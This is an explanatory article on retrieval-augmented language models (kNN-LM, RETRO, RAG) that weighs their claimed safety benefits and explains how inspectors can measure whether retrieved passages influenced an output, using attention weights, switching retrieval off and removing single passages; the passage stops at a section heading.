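# The safety of language models that retrieve text from a database

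## Language models that look text up, and the safety claims made for them

A retrieval-augmented language model searches a stored collection of text while it writes and bases its output partly on the passages it finds. An ordinary language model's knowledge of the world comes from training and is stored in the model's internal numbers, which nobody can simply read. Several research groups published retrieval designs from 2019 onwards, mainly to make models more accurate. Some of these researchers also saw safety advantages, since a person can read the passages the model received and remove a bad one. But the model can also copy from the collection, which may contain private or harmful text.

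### Knowledge in weights and knowledge in text

A language model handles text as tokens, short units that are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris". The software then chooses a token, usually a likely one, appends it and repeats the calculation. The calculation depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text.

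The model picks up facts as a by-product of this process. Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights alone, without retrieving anything, and it is hard to check or correct. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such knowledge as implicit, expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. If a model gives the wrong capital for a country, its developer cannot fix the error by editing a line in a file, or look up which document the error came from.

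The owner of a retrieval database, which some papers call a datastore, splits documents into passages, stores them as text and builds a search index over them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, pointed out that such a memory is "human-readable" and "human-writable", meaning that people can read its contents and edit them to change the text available to the model.

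The component that searches the database is the retriever. Older retrievers count matching words. Many newer ones compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. A neural network computes them so that similar texts get similar lists. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote". The two phrases share only one word, but nearly the same words can follow them, so a good embedding places them close together. To search, the retriever computes an embedding of the current text, measures its distance to the stored embeddings and returns the closest entries, called the nearest neighbours. With billions of entries, a full comparison would take too long, so the software sorts the entries into clusters beforehand and searches only the most promising ones. Distance measures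 only resemblance, so a false or abusive passage on the right subject can be as close to a question as an accurate one.

### Three designs

kNN-LM, the design of Khandelwal and colleagues, looks text up at every single token. Its database has one entry for each token of a text collection: an embedding of the words that came before, together with the token that followed. The retriever finds the stored contexts most like the current one (1,024 of them in the main experiments), and the tokens that followed them yield a second set of next-token probabilities. The system then mixes these with the model's own. Retrieved text therefore enters at the very end, after the model has finished its calculation, and the weights need no further training. On a standard Wikipedia test, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better) fell from 18.65 to 16.12. More surprisingly,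 a model trained on 100 million tokens, with lookup over about 3 billion, predicted better than a model trained on all 3 billion.

DeepMind introduced RETRO two years later in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021). RETRO splits text into chunks of 64 tokens. When the model finishes a chunk, the retriever looks for similar chunks in the database and returns each one with the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document. These neighbours feed into the network's inner layers while it computes the next chunk. The first chunk gets no retrieved text. With a database of 1.75 trillion tokens at evaluation, Borgeaud and colleagues reported results comparable to GPT-3's on a broad collection of test texts, using 25 times fewer parameters. A developer must build and train extra layers to process the neighbours.

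Lewis and colleagues introduced the name retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, for their own system. It searches once, with the user's question, before it writes anything, and adds the passages it finds to the question as input. Their database was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. They trained part of the retriever together with the model that writes the answer. The name now mostly refers to a simpler setup, in which an existing retriever puts passages into the prompt of an existing model. A typical prompt, from *R³AG* (2026), has an instruction to answer from the given document, followed by the five best passages with their titles and then the question. For comparison, the prompt without retrieval instructs the model to answer from its own knowledge.

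This last design is the one in common use. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its parameters. They note that the main alternative, further training, requires weights that many providers do not release. One reason to prefer RAG to kNN-LM, according to *Beyond Independent Passages* (2025), is that mixing in probabilities at the end makes little use of the model's ability to reason about what the documents contain. Some newer systems let the model decide during a task whether to search, what to search for and how often. DeepMind's researchers made their safety claims for RETRO, which processes retrieved passages through purpose-built layers, so those claims may not hold for systems that paste passages into a prompt.

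### Fixed databases and live search

The three original designs all draw on a fixed collection. In the pipelines that Tang and colleagues review, the owner splits and indexes the documents before the first query arrives. The owner can therefore choose and filter the documents, record where each one came from, and test the model with the same text that users will draw on. The owner may still add or remove documents, but strangers can change the collection only if the owner takes in their text.

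Live web search gives an operator much less control over the text. The chatbot BlenderBot 2.0, which Borgeaud and colleagues contrast with their own work, was trained to write internet queries during a conversation. It retrieves passages from pages that other people wrote and can change at any time. An operator can block a site or screen the results as they arrive, but cannot review the whole collection in advance or correct an error at its source.

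The larger a fixed database is, the harder it is to review. In DeepMind's announcement of RETRO, Borgeaud and colleagues equate 2 trillion tokens with 175 full lifetimes of continuous reading. Nobody will read through a database that large, so reviewers have to rely on automatic filters, spot checks and searches after someone complains.

Smaller databases are easier to manage, and there is some evidence that they keep most of the benefit of retrieval. Singh and colleagues trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and varied the size of the database. At the median, a database with one token per parameter delivered 91% of the largest gain they saw. For their biggest model, that would be a database roughly the size of English Wikipedia. However, the models are small by current standards, and the gain is in the probability that a model gives to the correct answer on benchmark questions,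 so the result may not carry over to a hospital's or a law firm's needs. A manageable size also doesn't guarantee good contents. Lewis and colleagues conceded that Wikipedia, or any other source, will probably never be entirely factual or free of bias.

### The claims made for RETRO

In a short part of their paper on privacy, safety and fairness, Borgeaud and colleagues argue that retrieval eases some known dangers of large language models and aggravates others. The dangers they consider are that these models memorise parts of their training data, cost a great deal to retrain, and produce toxic language, meaning abusive or hateful text.

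The authors hold that retrieval gives more insight into a model's outputs, because a person can view and modify the retrieved passages. They illustrate this with samples of generated text beside the passages retrieved for them. One sample starts from a prompt about beavers. Without retrieval, the model drifts to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos, whereas with retrieval it stays on beavers and reuses phrases from the retrieved passages. The authors chose the prompt themselves, so the sample shows what an inspector might see in a favourable case, not how often the retrieved passages explain the output.

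They also see a way to make corrections after training. The operator can filter out data that turns out to elicit biased or toxic text, and can erase private text from the database so that the model no longer retrieves it. Updating the database to keep the model current also costs orders of magnitude less than retraining the model.

An experiment by Lewis and colleagues from the year before supports the point about updating. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each post, using a Wikipedia index from one date or the other. The system named the right person in 70% of cases for 2016 and 68% for 2018 when the index matched the year, but in only 12% and 4% when it did not. The weights stayed the same, so swapping the index was enough to change most of the answers. The test is favourable, though, because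 Wikipedia states plainly who holds an office. Removing a harmful idea that many documents express in different words is much harder.

Borgeaud and colleagues write that retrieval makes the privacy problem worse. An ordinary model may reproduce a passage it happened to memorise, but RETRO can copy directly from its training data while it writes. In another of their samples, both models are given the opening lines of *Hamlet*. The model without retrieval invents a repetitive dialogue, while the model with retrieval continues the actual scene with only a few mistakes. Borgeaud and colleagues present this as a success, and it is one for a public text like *Hamlet*, but the same copying would leak private information if the database held someone's medical correspondence.

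Another suggestion for protecting privacy is that developers of future systems could train the weights with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the finished model, and keep personal material only in the database, where they can delete it. RETRO's own weights, however, were trained on the same text that fills its database.

According to the RETRO paper, filtering can also reduce bias, but without careful analysis retrieval may amplify biases already in the documents, and the selection of documents can introduce a new one. Suppose a database contains equally many articles for and against a policy, but the retriever ranks one side's articles higher because their wording is closer to how people usually phrase the question. The model would then receive mostly that side's articles, and an audit of the database alone would not reveal the problem. The paper shows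 that RETRO exploits overlap between test passages and its training data more strongly than an ordinary model does. It reports no measurements of toxicity, bias or leaks of private text, and calls for further work on how retrieval affects bias and toxicity. The paper tests RETRO's predictive accuracy thoroughly, but its safety claims are best read as reasoned expectations.

### The wider case for attributable models

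Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) go much further in their position paper, *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*. They argue that retrieval-augmented models should replace purely parametric ones as the next generation of language models. They say parametric models have five weaknesses: they make factual errors, especially about rarely mentioned subjects; their outputs are hard to verify; training texts are hard to remove from them; they are costly to adapt to new material; and they are very large.

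Much of Asai and colleagues' argument depends on attribution, the ability to say which text supports an output. A person or a program can check a retrieval model's answer against the passages the model received. They cite earlier studies in which models that used evidence while writing gave more accurate attributions than the alternative of answering first and then searching for a document that agrees.

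They also argue that attribution helps with removal. Once the operator knows which document lies behind an unwanted output, they can exclude it from the database, which lowers the risk that the model repeats it word for word. They add that models perform well even on database material they never trained on. This is a stronger arrangement than RETRO's, because if a publisher withdraws a book that was only ever in the database, the model's weights were never trained on that copy.

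Although leading advocates of retrieval wrote the paper, it acknowledges that retrieval may not completely cure hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and reports only marginal gains on reasoning tasks. It particularly criticizes the practice of placing retrieved text in front of a ready-made model's prompt. According to the paper, the retriever and the model then interact only shallowly, which leads models to make statements that the passages do not support and to be easily distracted by irrelevant text. The paper calls for designs that integrate the two more closely, but two years later the prompt-based method is still the most common.

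### What the claims take for granted

The case for inspection assumes that the output depends on the passages shown. But a list of passages shows only what the model had available, which *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) distinguishes from what the model used. On one set of questions, an early system by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved document contained the answer. When it wrote about Hemingway, the retrieved documents seemed to matter for the start of a book title but hardly at all for the rest, and the same base model could finish "The Sun Also Rises" from its weights without retrieval. An inspector therefore needs a way to tell whether a passage had any effect.

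Citations raise a related problem. If the model writes its own references, it predicts their tokens just as it predicts the rest of the answer. A reference may point to a passage that supports the sentence but had no part in producing it.

Deleting a document from the database doesn't change the model's weights or remove copies and paraphrases elsewhere in the collection. Singh and colleagues found that retrieving documents from a model's own training data preserved 72 to 92% of the gain from retrieving new ones. Training had evidently not made that text fully usable from the weights alone, which suggests that deleting it from the database would have a real effect. But the weights may still retain some of the information, in which case deletion would only make it harder to access.

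A model may be unsafe even if its owner vets every document in the database. The model still draws on the knowledge stored in its parameters for every answer, and it can combine harmless passages in ways that no one reviewing the documents individually would have considered.

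## How retrieved text enters a prediction and what an inspector can see

An inspector trying to tell whether a retrieved passage affected an answer needs to know where the passage entered the calculation. Retrieved text enters at the end in kNN-LM, partway through the network in RETRO, and before the first layer in RAG. In general, the earlier the text enters, the more the network can do with it and the harder it is to separate its effect from the effect of the weights.

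### kNN-LM

In kNN-LM, each neighbour adds weight to the token that followed its stored context. The weight is exp(−distance/temperature), so a close neighbour counts for much more than a distant one. The temperature is a fixed setting that controls how sharply the weight falls with distance. Khandelwal and colleagues left it out of their formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) includes it.

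Call the text so far x and a candidate for the next token y. The retrieval probability p_kNN(y|x) is the total weight of the neighbours that y followed, divided by the total weight of all the neighbours. The system then mixes it with the model's own probability, p_LM(y|x):

p(y|x) = λ p_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y|x)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much retrieval counts.

Suppose the retriever returns three neighbours at distances 1, 1 and 2, with a temperature of 1 and λ = 0.25. Word A followed the first two neighbours, and a different word followed the third. The neighbours' weights are about 0.368, 0.368 and 0.135, so p_kNN(A) is 0.736 divided by 0.871, or about 0.845. If the model alone gives A a probability of 0.10, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.845 + 0.75 × 0.10, or about 0.286. Retrieval supplies 0.211 of that, or about 74%, and the model supplies the rest.

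This split is exact because the formula adds the two parts. An inspector with a complete log can also divide retrieval's part among the neighbours. In the example, the first two neighbours each supply about 37% of A's probability.

Khandelwal and colleagues print several logs of this kind. In one, an excerpt from a Wikipedia article about a touring New Zealand rugby team stops at "Having made a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". The model alone gave that word a probability of 0.124, while retrieval gave it 0.998, nearly all of it from one stored sentence about the same team. With λ at 0.25, the final probability would be about 0.34, and an inspector could trace 73% of it to retrieval, almost all through that one sentence.

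A log can be harder to interpret. In another example, the text describes a mushroom and breaks off at "In age, it". The nearest neighbour led to the correct word, "develops", but it describes a morel, which belongs to a different genus from the mushroom. Other neighbours had almost the same weight and led to "generally" and "has". The retrieved text seems to have supplied a common way to continue a sentence and no fact about the mushroom. The log shows where a word came from, but a person still has to judge whether the source is evidence for the claim. The examples were also chosen from cases in which retrieval helped, so typical logs may be less clear.

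Retrieval can add at most λ to any word's probability, so anyone who knows λ knows the limit of retrieval's influence. Khandelwal and colleagues got their best results with λ at 0.25 when the database and the test text both came from Wikipedia, and at 0.65 when a model trained on Wikipedia used a database of books. Borgeaud and colleagues settled on 0.118 when they rebuilt kNN-LM to compare it with RETRO. Two kNN-LM systems can therefore depend on their databases to very different degrees.

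The split shows how much each neighbour contributed to the final probability, which differs from how much that probability would change if the neighbour were missing. In the worked example, the first neighbour supplies 0.106 of A's probability of 0.286. If the operator deletes that neighbour, the remaining two share the whole retrieval probability, and A's final probability falls only to about 0.258. In a real system, the next-closest entry would also take the deleted one's place. If many documents contain the same phrase, deleting the one at the top of the log may change very little.

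The split also applies to only one token at a time. If retrieval causes the model to choose a particular name, that name becomes part of the text and affects the model's own probabilities for the following words. In a log, most of the sentence would then appear to come from the weights, even though retrieval had started it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses the same problem for text in prompts. It builds a graph in which influence can pass from a prompt token to a generated token and then to later ones, and it sums the influence along these routes.

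### Why the retriever chose those neighbours

The log lists the neighbours and their distances, but it doesn't show why one stored context was closer than another. In kNN-LM, an embedding is a list of 1,024 numbers from inside the model's final layer, and no single number has a known meaning. Khandelwal and colleagues tried six points in that layer and kept the one that gave the best predictions. They had no reason to prefer numbers a person could interpret.

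Shared wording explains only a little of the similarity. Retrieval by embedding improved perplexity by 1.9, while a model that counts short sequences of words, used in its place, improved it by only about 0.2. The embeddings must therefore capture something beyond matching phrases. Each embedding also summarises a long stretch of preceding text, at least 1,536 tokens in the main Wikipedia experiments, so an inspector who sees only the last sentence of a neighbour sees a small part of what determined its embedding.

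The search is also approximate. For each token, Khandelwal and colleagues' retriever searched only 32 of the database's 4,096 clusters, so a closer entry in another cluster would never appear in the log. This limit matters as much as the embeddings in explaining why the model used one document instead of a better one.

An inspector can change a few words of the query and check whether the ranking moves. This might reveal, for example, that a retriever favours one side's vocabulary. But the test only shows how the retriever behaves on the queries tried, and it may behave differently on the next one. Every design that searches by embedding has this problem, including RETRO and most RAG systems. A retriever that counts matching words is much easier to explain, because the inspector can list the words that produced the score.

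An inspector also cannot read the complete record the way one might read a list of sources, because a 500-token answer with 1,024 neighbours per token generates more than half a million neighbour records. Most have negligible weight, so software can filter them out.

### RETRO

RETRO searches once per chunk of 64 tokens, which makes very large databases practical. Borgeaud and colleagues calculate that kNN-LM needs 15 terabytes to store embeddings for the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, while RETRO's index takes 215 gigabytes. Searching by chunk also gives the inspector fewer and longer passages to read.

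A chunk's embedding is the average of the outputs that BERT, an older language model, produces for that chunk. RETRO's training never changes BERT, so the stored embeddings remain valid throughout. Each neighbour is 128 tokens long and consists of a matching chunk followed by its continuation. The search compares only the first half, so the second half may be about something else even when the first matches the current text well.

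A small network, the encoder, turns the neighbours' tokens into lists of numbers. It also receives the main model's internal state for the chunk that triggered the search. The same passage can therefore produce different numbers in different contexts, so the logged text alone does not determine what the main model receives.

The main model uses the encoded neighbours through chunked cross-attention. Attention is a method for combining information from many positions in a text. For each position in the chunk being written, the layer scores every token in the neighbours, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the encoded tokens. In the paper's notation, the simplest version is

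CA(h, Y) = softmax(Y K Qᵀ h) Y V

where h is the internal state at one position and Y contains the encoded neighbours. K, Q and V are tables of numbers that the model learns in training, and softmax is the operation that converts scores into weights. The model adds the result to the internal state and continues. It does this in every third layer from the sixth onwards, which works out at nine of the 32 layers in the largest version.

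An inspector can log the full text of the neighbours, their distances, the documents they came from and all the cross-attention weights. Unlike kNN-LM, RETRO never produces a separate retrieval probability. After the sixth layer, its internal state combines information from the neighbours with information from the model's own weights, and 26 more layers process this mixture before the model makes a prediction.

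RETRO also has no setting like λ. How much it relies on its neighbours depends on what it learned in training, and even its developers had to infer this from test scores. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, RETRO answered 45.5% correctly, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without retrieval. A rival system called FiD, which also reads retrieved passages, reached 51.4%. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that FiD relied more on the passages and suggested that future work find ways to force RETRO to do the same.

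### Why the latest neighbours are not enough

The samples in the RETRO paper show each generated chunk beside the neighbours retrieved for it, which the model uses to write the next chunk. Colours mark the phrases that a chunk shares with the previous chunk's neighbours, and vary with the length of the match. This is a good way to detect copying, but it misses paraphrases, and a shared phrase could also have come from the model's weights.

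The colours also leave out most of the retrieved text that might have affected a chunk. Cross-attention gives a chunk direct access only to the neighbours retrieved for the previous chunk. But RETRO also has self-attention layers, which let each position draw on the internal states of all earlier positions in the text. Those states contain information from earlier neighbours, so, as Borgeaud and colleagues point out, any token can depend on every set of neighbours retrieved up to that point.

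The model handles up to 2,048 tokens at a time, or 32 chunks. With two neighbours per search, the last chunk has direct access to two passages and indirect access to 60 more. Suppose the model is writing a long article about a medicine, and an early search returns a passage with the wrong dose. Fifteen chunks later, the model summarises the treatment and repeats the error. If the neighbours retrieved for the chunk just before the summary are all accurate, an inspector who checks only those would wrongly attribute the error to the model's weights.

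Keeping the complete list of neighbours partly solves this, because the faulty passage will be on it. The inspector must still work out which of the 62 passages affected the prediction.

Outside researchers couldn't examine the original system, because DeepMind released neither its code nor the trained models. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, therefore rebuilt it, with up to 9.5 billion parameters and a database of 330 billion tokens. They had to settle some details that the original paper leaves open and that affect what a log contains. A prompt shorter than 64 tokens would normally get no neighbours, so they add filler on its left to complete the chunk. They also let the operator choose how many tokens the model writes before the next search. With a setting of one, the neighbours can change at every token and the number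 of searches rises 64-fold. Two systems with the same name and database may therefore retrieve different passages for the same question.

Wang and colleagues also tried a variant that puts the most relevant passage into the main model's input and passes the others through the encoder. The score on Natural Questions rose from 40.9% to 54.1%. The variant is partly a RAG system, and the result may help explain why developers like to put passages in the prompt.

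### RAG

A RAG model processes the retrieved passages and the question as one sequence of tokens. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the input as a prompt plus a set of context units, which may be retrieved documents, worked examples or earlier parts of a conversation.

This makes the first part of an inspection easy, because the operator can save the exact prompt and anyone can read it. Five passages of 100 words take a few minutes to read and contain everything the retriever contributed. This design has no equivalent of the encoder in RETRO or the fragments in kNN-LM.

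Finding out how the passages in the prompt affected the output is harder than in kNN-LM and at least as hard as in RETRO. No component of the model is reserved for retrieved text. Each layer has several attention heads, each of which computes its own weights over all the earlier positions in the prompt. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model by current standards, has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so it computes 672 sets of weights for every token it generates.

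These heads also pass information along in steps. In a typical RAG prompt, the passages come first and the question last. After the first layer, the internal states at the question's words may already include information from the passages, so a later head that gives most of its weight to a word in the question may be passing on a fact from a passage. Between the attention steps, other parts of each layer transform this mixture using knowledge the model acquired in training, so an inspector can't read the retrieved text's contribution directly from the final probability.

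### Do attention weights show influence?

Attention weights are convenient to inspect because the model already computes them. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether a high weight on one passage is good evidence that the answer came from it.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined an older type of network that reads a text in both directions and has a single attention layer. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They ranked words by attention and by how much leaving each one out changed the prediction, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets.

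They also argued that different attention should lead to a different prediction. In one negative film review, the network's attention was concentrated on the word "waste". They constructed a different set of attention weights concentrated on "was", left the rest of the network unchanged, and got practically the same prediction. Someone who saw only the second set would have attributed the prediction to "was", a word that carries no opinion.

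Attention agreed much better with another importance measure (0.48 to 0.84) in simpler networks that process each word separately. A likely reason is that each position in the more complex network already contains information about the surrounding words, so the weight on a position doesn't reflect that word alone. If so, the problem should be worse in today's language models, which mix information across positions again at every layer.

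Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the film-review experiment. They argued that a network learns its attention together with its other layers, so replacing the attention weights by hand for one review at a time is weak evidence of what a trained model would do. They instead trained whole models that made the same predictions with different attention, but the attention patterns differed less from the original than those Jain and Wallace had constructed.

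They then gave the weights from each model to a very simple network that used them to classify texts. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 when all words had equal weight, and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original attention had evidently captured something about which words matter. Two of Jain and Wallace's news datasets were poor tests of the question, because a model with equal weights did almost as well on them as one with learned attention.

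Wiegreffe and Pinter argue more broadly that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects what the network did. But they find the correlation results convincing and warn researchers against treating attention as the one true account of a model's reasoning.

An auditor who wants to know whether a private or false document affected an answer needs a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects how the model actually produced the answer. An explanation that is merely plausible could mislead the auditor. *ICE* (2026) reports practically no correlation between faithfulness and plausibility, with a correlation of at most 0.033 for attention in three language models.

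### Evidence from newer models

The 2019 experiments can't settle the question for language models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls it contested and notes that earlier studies mostly examined networks that classify texts. More recent work on the kind of network used in today's language models has found several ways attention can mislead.

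Important inputs may receive hardly any attention. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a small network trained on a problem in number theory, in which each input corresponds to a particular number. The researchers altered the internal states at each position and measured the effect on the output. The input for 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention. The input for 11 was one of the two that received the most attention, but it was not among the ten with the largest effect.

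Attention may also reflect a token's position. *RIFT* (2026) tested attention flow, a method that follows attention weights through all the layers. In models of the Qwen3 family, it ranked tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. In a RAG system, such a method would rank whichever passage came first highest. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) describes how tokens such as delimiters also collect attention without contributing content, and corrects for this by counting only the attention within the retrieved text.

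In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025), researchers changed the answer in a passage, and the model sometimes answered from its parametric knowledge instead. Even then, the attention head they used for attribution gave high weight to the altered answer. An inspector relying on that head would have wrongly concluded that the model's answer came from the passage, which contradicted it.

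Attention weights still contain useful information. The method in *RIFT* uses them to search for the strongest path from each token to the answer. Across 576 prompts and four models, it predicted the measured influence of tokens better than attention flow did in every planned comparison. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) report in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that averaging over all heads works well for some models and badly for others. They got better results by learning how much weight to give each head. To learn these weights, they removed random parts of the input in 2,000 examples and found the combination of heads that best predicted the effects.

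In this approach, the removal experiments show what matters, and attention is used to predict their results with less computation, which seems to be its most defensible use. But the results also depend on how the text is removed. In *ICE*, attention picked out influential words for one Llama model in 86.4% of comparisons when words were deleted, but in only 42.6% when they were replaced with other text. Chance would give about 50%. For a Qwen model on the same task, both methods gave about 77%.

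The same doubts apply to RETRO's cross-attention weights. These weights cover only retrieved text, so delimiters in the user's prompt can't distort them, but they don't show what later layers did with the information. Borgeaud and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace when they write that the outputs of large models are hard to interpret. They make the more modest claim that people can view and change the neighbours RETRO retrieves.

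### The three designs compared

The table applies when the operator keeps full logs and has access to the model's internal calculations. "Approximately" refers to estimates from attention weights and from experiments that remove a passage and rerun the model.

| What an inspector may want to know | kNN-LM | RETRO | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which stored text the retriever returned | Exactly, but with up to 1,024 entries per token | Exactly, as passages of 128 tokens | Exactly, as readable passages in the prompt |
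| How highly the retriever ranked each entry | Exactly | Exactly | Exactly |
| What the numbers in the embeddings mean | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all, unless the retriever matches words instead |
| How much of a token's probability came from retrieval | Exactly | Approximately | Approximately |
| How much one entry contributed to that token | Exactly | Approximately | Approximately |
| How earlier retrieved text affected later words | Approximately, through the words already written | Approximately, through written words and internal states | Approximately, through written words and internal states |
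| How the weights produced the model's own contribution | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |

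## Measuring how far an output depends on the retrieved text

Changing what the model receives and measuring how its predictions change is a more direct test than reading attention weights. Turning retrieval off shows how much the retrieved text matters overall, and removing passages one at a time can show which ones matter.

### Turning retrieval off

RETRO suits this test because an operator can skip the cross-attention layers that process the neighbours, which leaves an ordinary language model. Borgeaud and colleagues found that RETRO without its neighbours predicts text almost as well as a model of similar size trained without retrieval. The difference between running RETRO with and without neighbours therefore comes mostly from the retrieved text, and very little from losing layers the model had learned to use. They also added retrieval to finished models by training only new layers,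 so turning retrieval off restores the original model exactly.

Retrieval greatly improved predictions on Wikipedia articles and web pages. It helped slightly on news summaries, which contain only information from the article the model has just read, and did not help on a set of mathematics problems or a set of chat logs. On the Wikipedia test that Khandelwal and colleagues also used, perplexity was 22.96 without retrieval, 18.97 with a database of Wikipedia articles, and 3.92 with the full database of 1.8 trillion tokens. A perplexity of 3.92 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. This is suspiciously good, and Borgeaud and colleagues attributed it partly to text from the test articles that their duplicate filter had failed to remove from the database.

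To find out how much of the benefit came from such overlaps, they introduced a measure called filtered bits-per-byte. Bits per byte is the amount of information needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions, so a better model has a lower score. The researchers split the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens and retrieved each chunk's ten nearest neighbours from the training data. They then found the longest unbroken run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of these neighbours. Dividing the length of that run by the length of the chunk gives the overlap r, between 0 and 1. The measure scores only the chunks whose overlap is no higher than a threshold α:

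bpb(α) = (total bits for chunks with r ≤ α) / (total bytes in those chunks)

When α is 1, the measurement includes every chunk. If retrieval helped only with text that is already in the database, its benefit should disappear as α falls.

The benefit shrank, but at α = 12.5%, where a 64-token chunk shares at most eight tokens in a row with its neighbours, RETRO still predicted better than the model without retrieval. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that RETRO both copies from its neighbours and generalises from them, and that overlap with the test data explains only a modest part of its gains.

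However, the filter measures only the longest shared run. A 64-token chunk could contain six separate seven-token phrases from its neighbours and still pass, because the longest run is only 11% of the chunk. As many as 42 of its tokens could then be copies. Some of what looks like generalisation might therefore be copied short phrases.

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*. They built a version of RETRO similar to DeepMind's 425-million-parameter model and used a collection of 52 billion tokens. Retrieval reduced the model's loss by 11% overall. (Loss measures prediction error and is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability.) The reduction was 42% for computer code from GitHub and only 3% for Wikipedia.

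For each token, they then counted how many consecutive tokens ending with it also appeared in a neighbour that the model had received. A count of zero means the token appears nowhere in the neighbours, and a count of five means it completes a five-token phrase found in one of them. DeepMind's filter had instead compared each chunk with its own nearest neighbours, which the model doesn't receive until it has finished the chunk.

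Tokens with a count of five had 6% of the loss of tokens with a count of zero. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because stock phrases are easy to predict with or without a database. The change in each token's loss when retrieval was turned on is more informative. For tokens that appeared nowhere in the neighbours, retrieval helped about as often as it hurt, and was slightly harmful overall. For every count above zero it helped overall, and at counts of three or more it made hardly any tokens worse. Norlund and colleagues concluded that the gains came almost entirely from copying.

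Norlund and colleagues show convincingly where the gains from retrieval occur, but "copying" may be too narrow a description. If a retrieved passage gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened and the model correctly writes 1932, the token counts as overlapping whether the model matched a phrase or worked out what the sentence meant. Turning retrieval on and off tests whether it causes the gains, but sorting tokens by overlap shows only that the gains correlate with overlap. The model was also small. The researchers suspect that larger versions mainly improve on tokens that do not overlap, which they think would not change the conclusion.

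Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023), in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tested the effect of overlap by changing the retriever. They first found that the benefit of retrieval for each chunk correlated more strongly with the number of tokens it shared with its neighbours (rank correlation 0.494) than with closeness between embeddings (0.328). They then replaced the embedding retriever with BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by matching words, and left the rest of the model as it was. Perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with embeddings and 8.95 with BM25. Switching from embeddings to BM25 thus lowered perplexity by about 18%. (The paper reports 13.7%, which is the drop as a share of the perplexity without retrieval.) Neighbours with more words in common therefore helped the model more, at least at predicting text.

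Most of the neighbours that BM25 would have chosen were far down the embedding retriever's list. Only 17.6% of BM25's top four were among the embedding retriever's first 100 results, and 22.1% were in its first 1,000.

When a model copies heavily, an inspector can find the copied phrases with a simple text search of the logged neighbours. But the search misses paraphrases, opinions the model adopts from the neighbours, and totals it calculates from retrieved figures, so an inspector who relied on it would wrongly attribute these to the model's weights. The word-matching retriever's choices are easier to explain, and it also gave better predictions in this experiment.

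These studies also measured how well the model predicts existing human-written text. Doostmohammadi and colleagues did not examine text that the model writes freely. A RAG system instructed to summarise its passages may copy much less.

### Removing one passage

Turning retrieval off doesn't show which passage made the difference. Context ablation does this by removing a single passage and measuring how the probability of the answer changes. If q is the question, D is the set of retrieved passages and y is the answer the model gave, the effect of passage d is

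effect(d) = log p(y | q, D) − log p(y | q, D without d)

The operator deletes d from the prompt and runs the model again to compute the probability of the original answer. An effect of zero means the passage made no difference. With natural logarithms, an effect of 0.69 means removing the passage halves the answer's probability. A negative effect means the passage made the answer less likely. The operator needs access to the model's probabilities, but not to its weights.

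Scores for long answers can be misleading, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If removing a passage makes each token of a 200-token answer just 1% less likely, the answer loses 87% of its probability, even if none of its facts came from that passage. Scoring one statement at a time is more useful. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of removing a passage on a statement as the change in the statement's probability, given everything the model wrote before it.

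Earlier words in an output can hide a passage's influence, as with the token-by-token split in kNN-LM. Suppose a passage led the model to name a particular drug, and the next sentence lists side effects. If the inspector scores only that next sentence, the passage may get a score near zero because the drug's name is still in the text.

Ablation identifies the passages that caused a statement, including any that the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution, which readers usually expect from a citation, identifies sources that support the statement.

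### Duplicates and passages that work together

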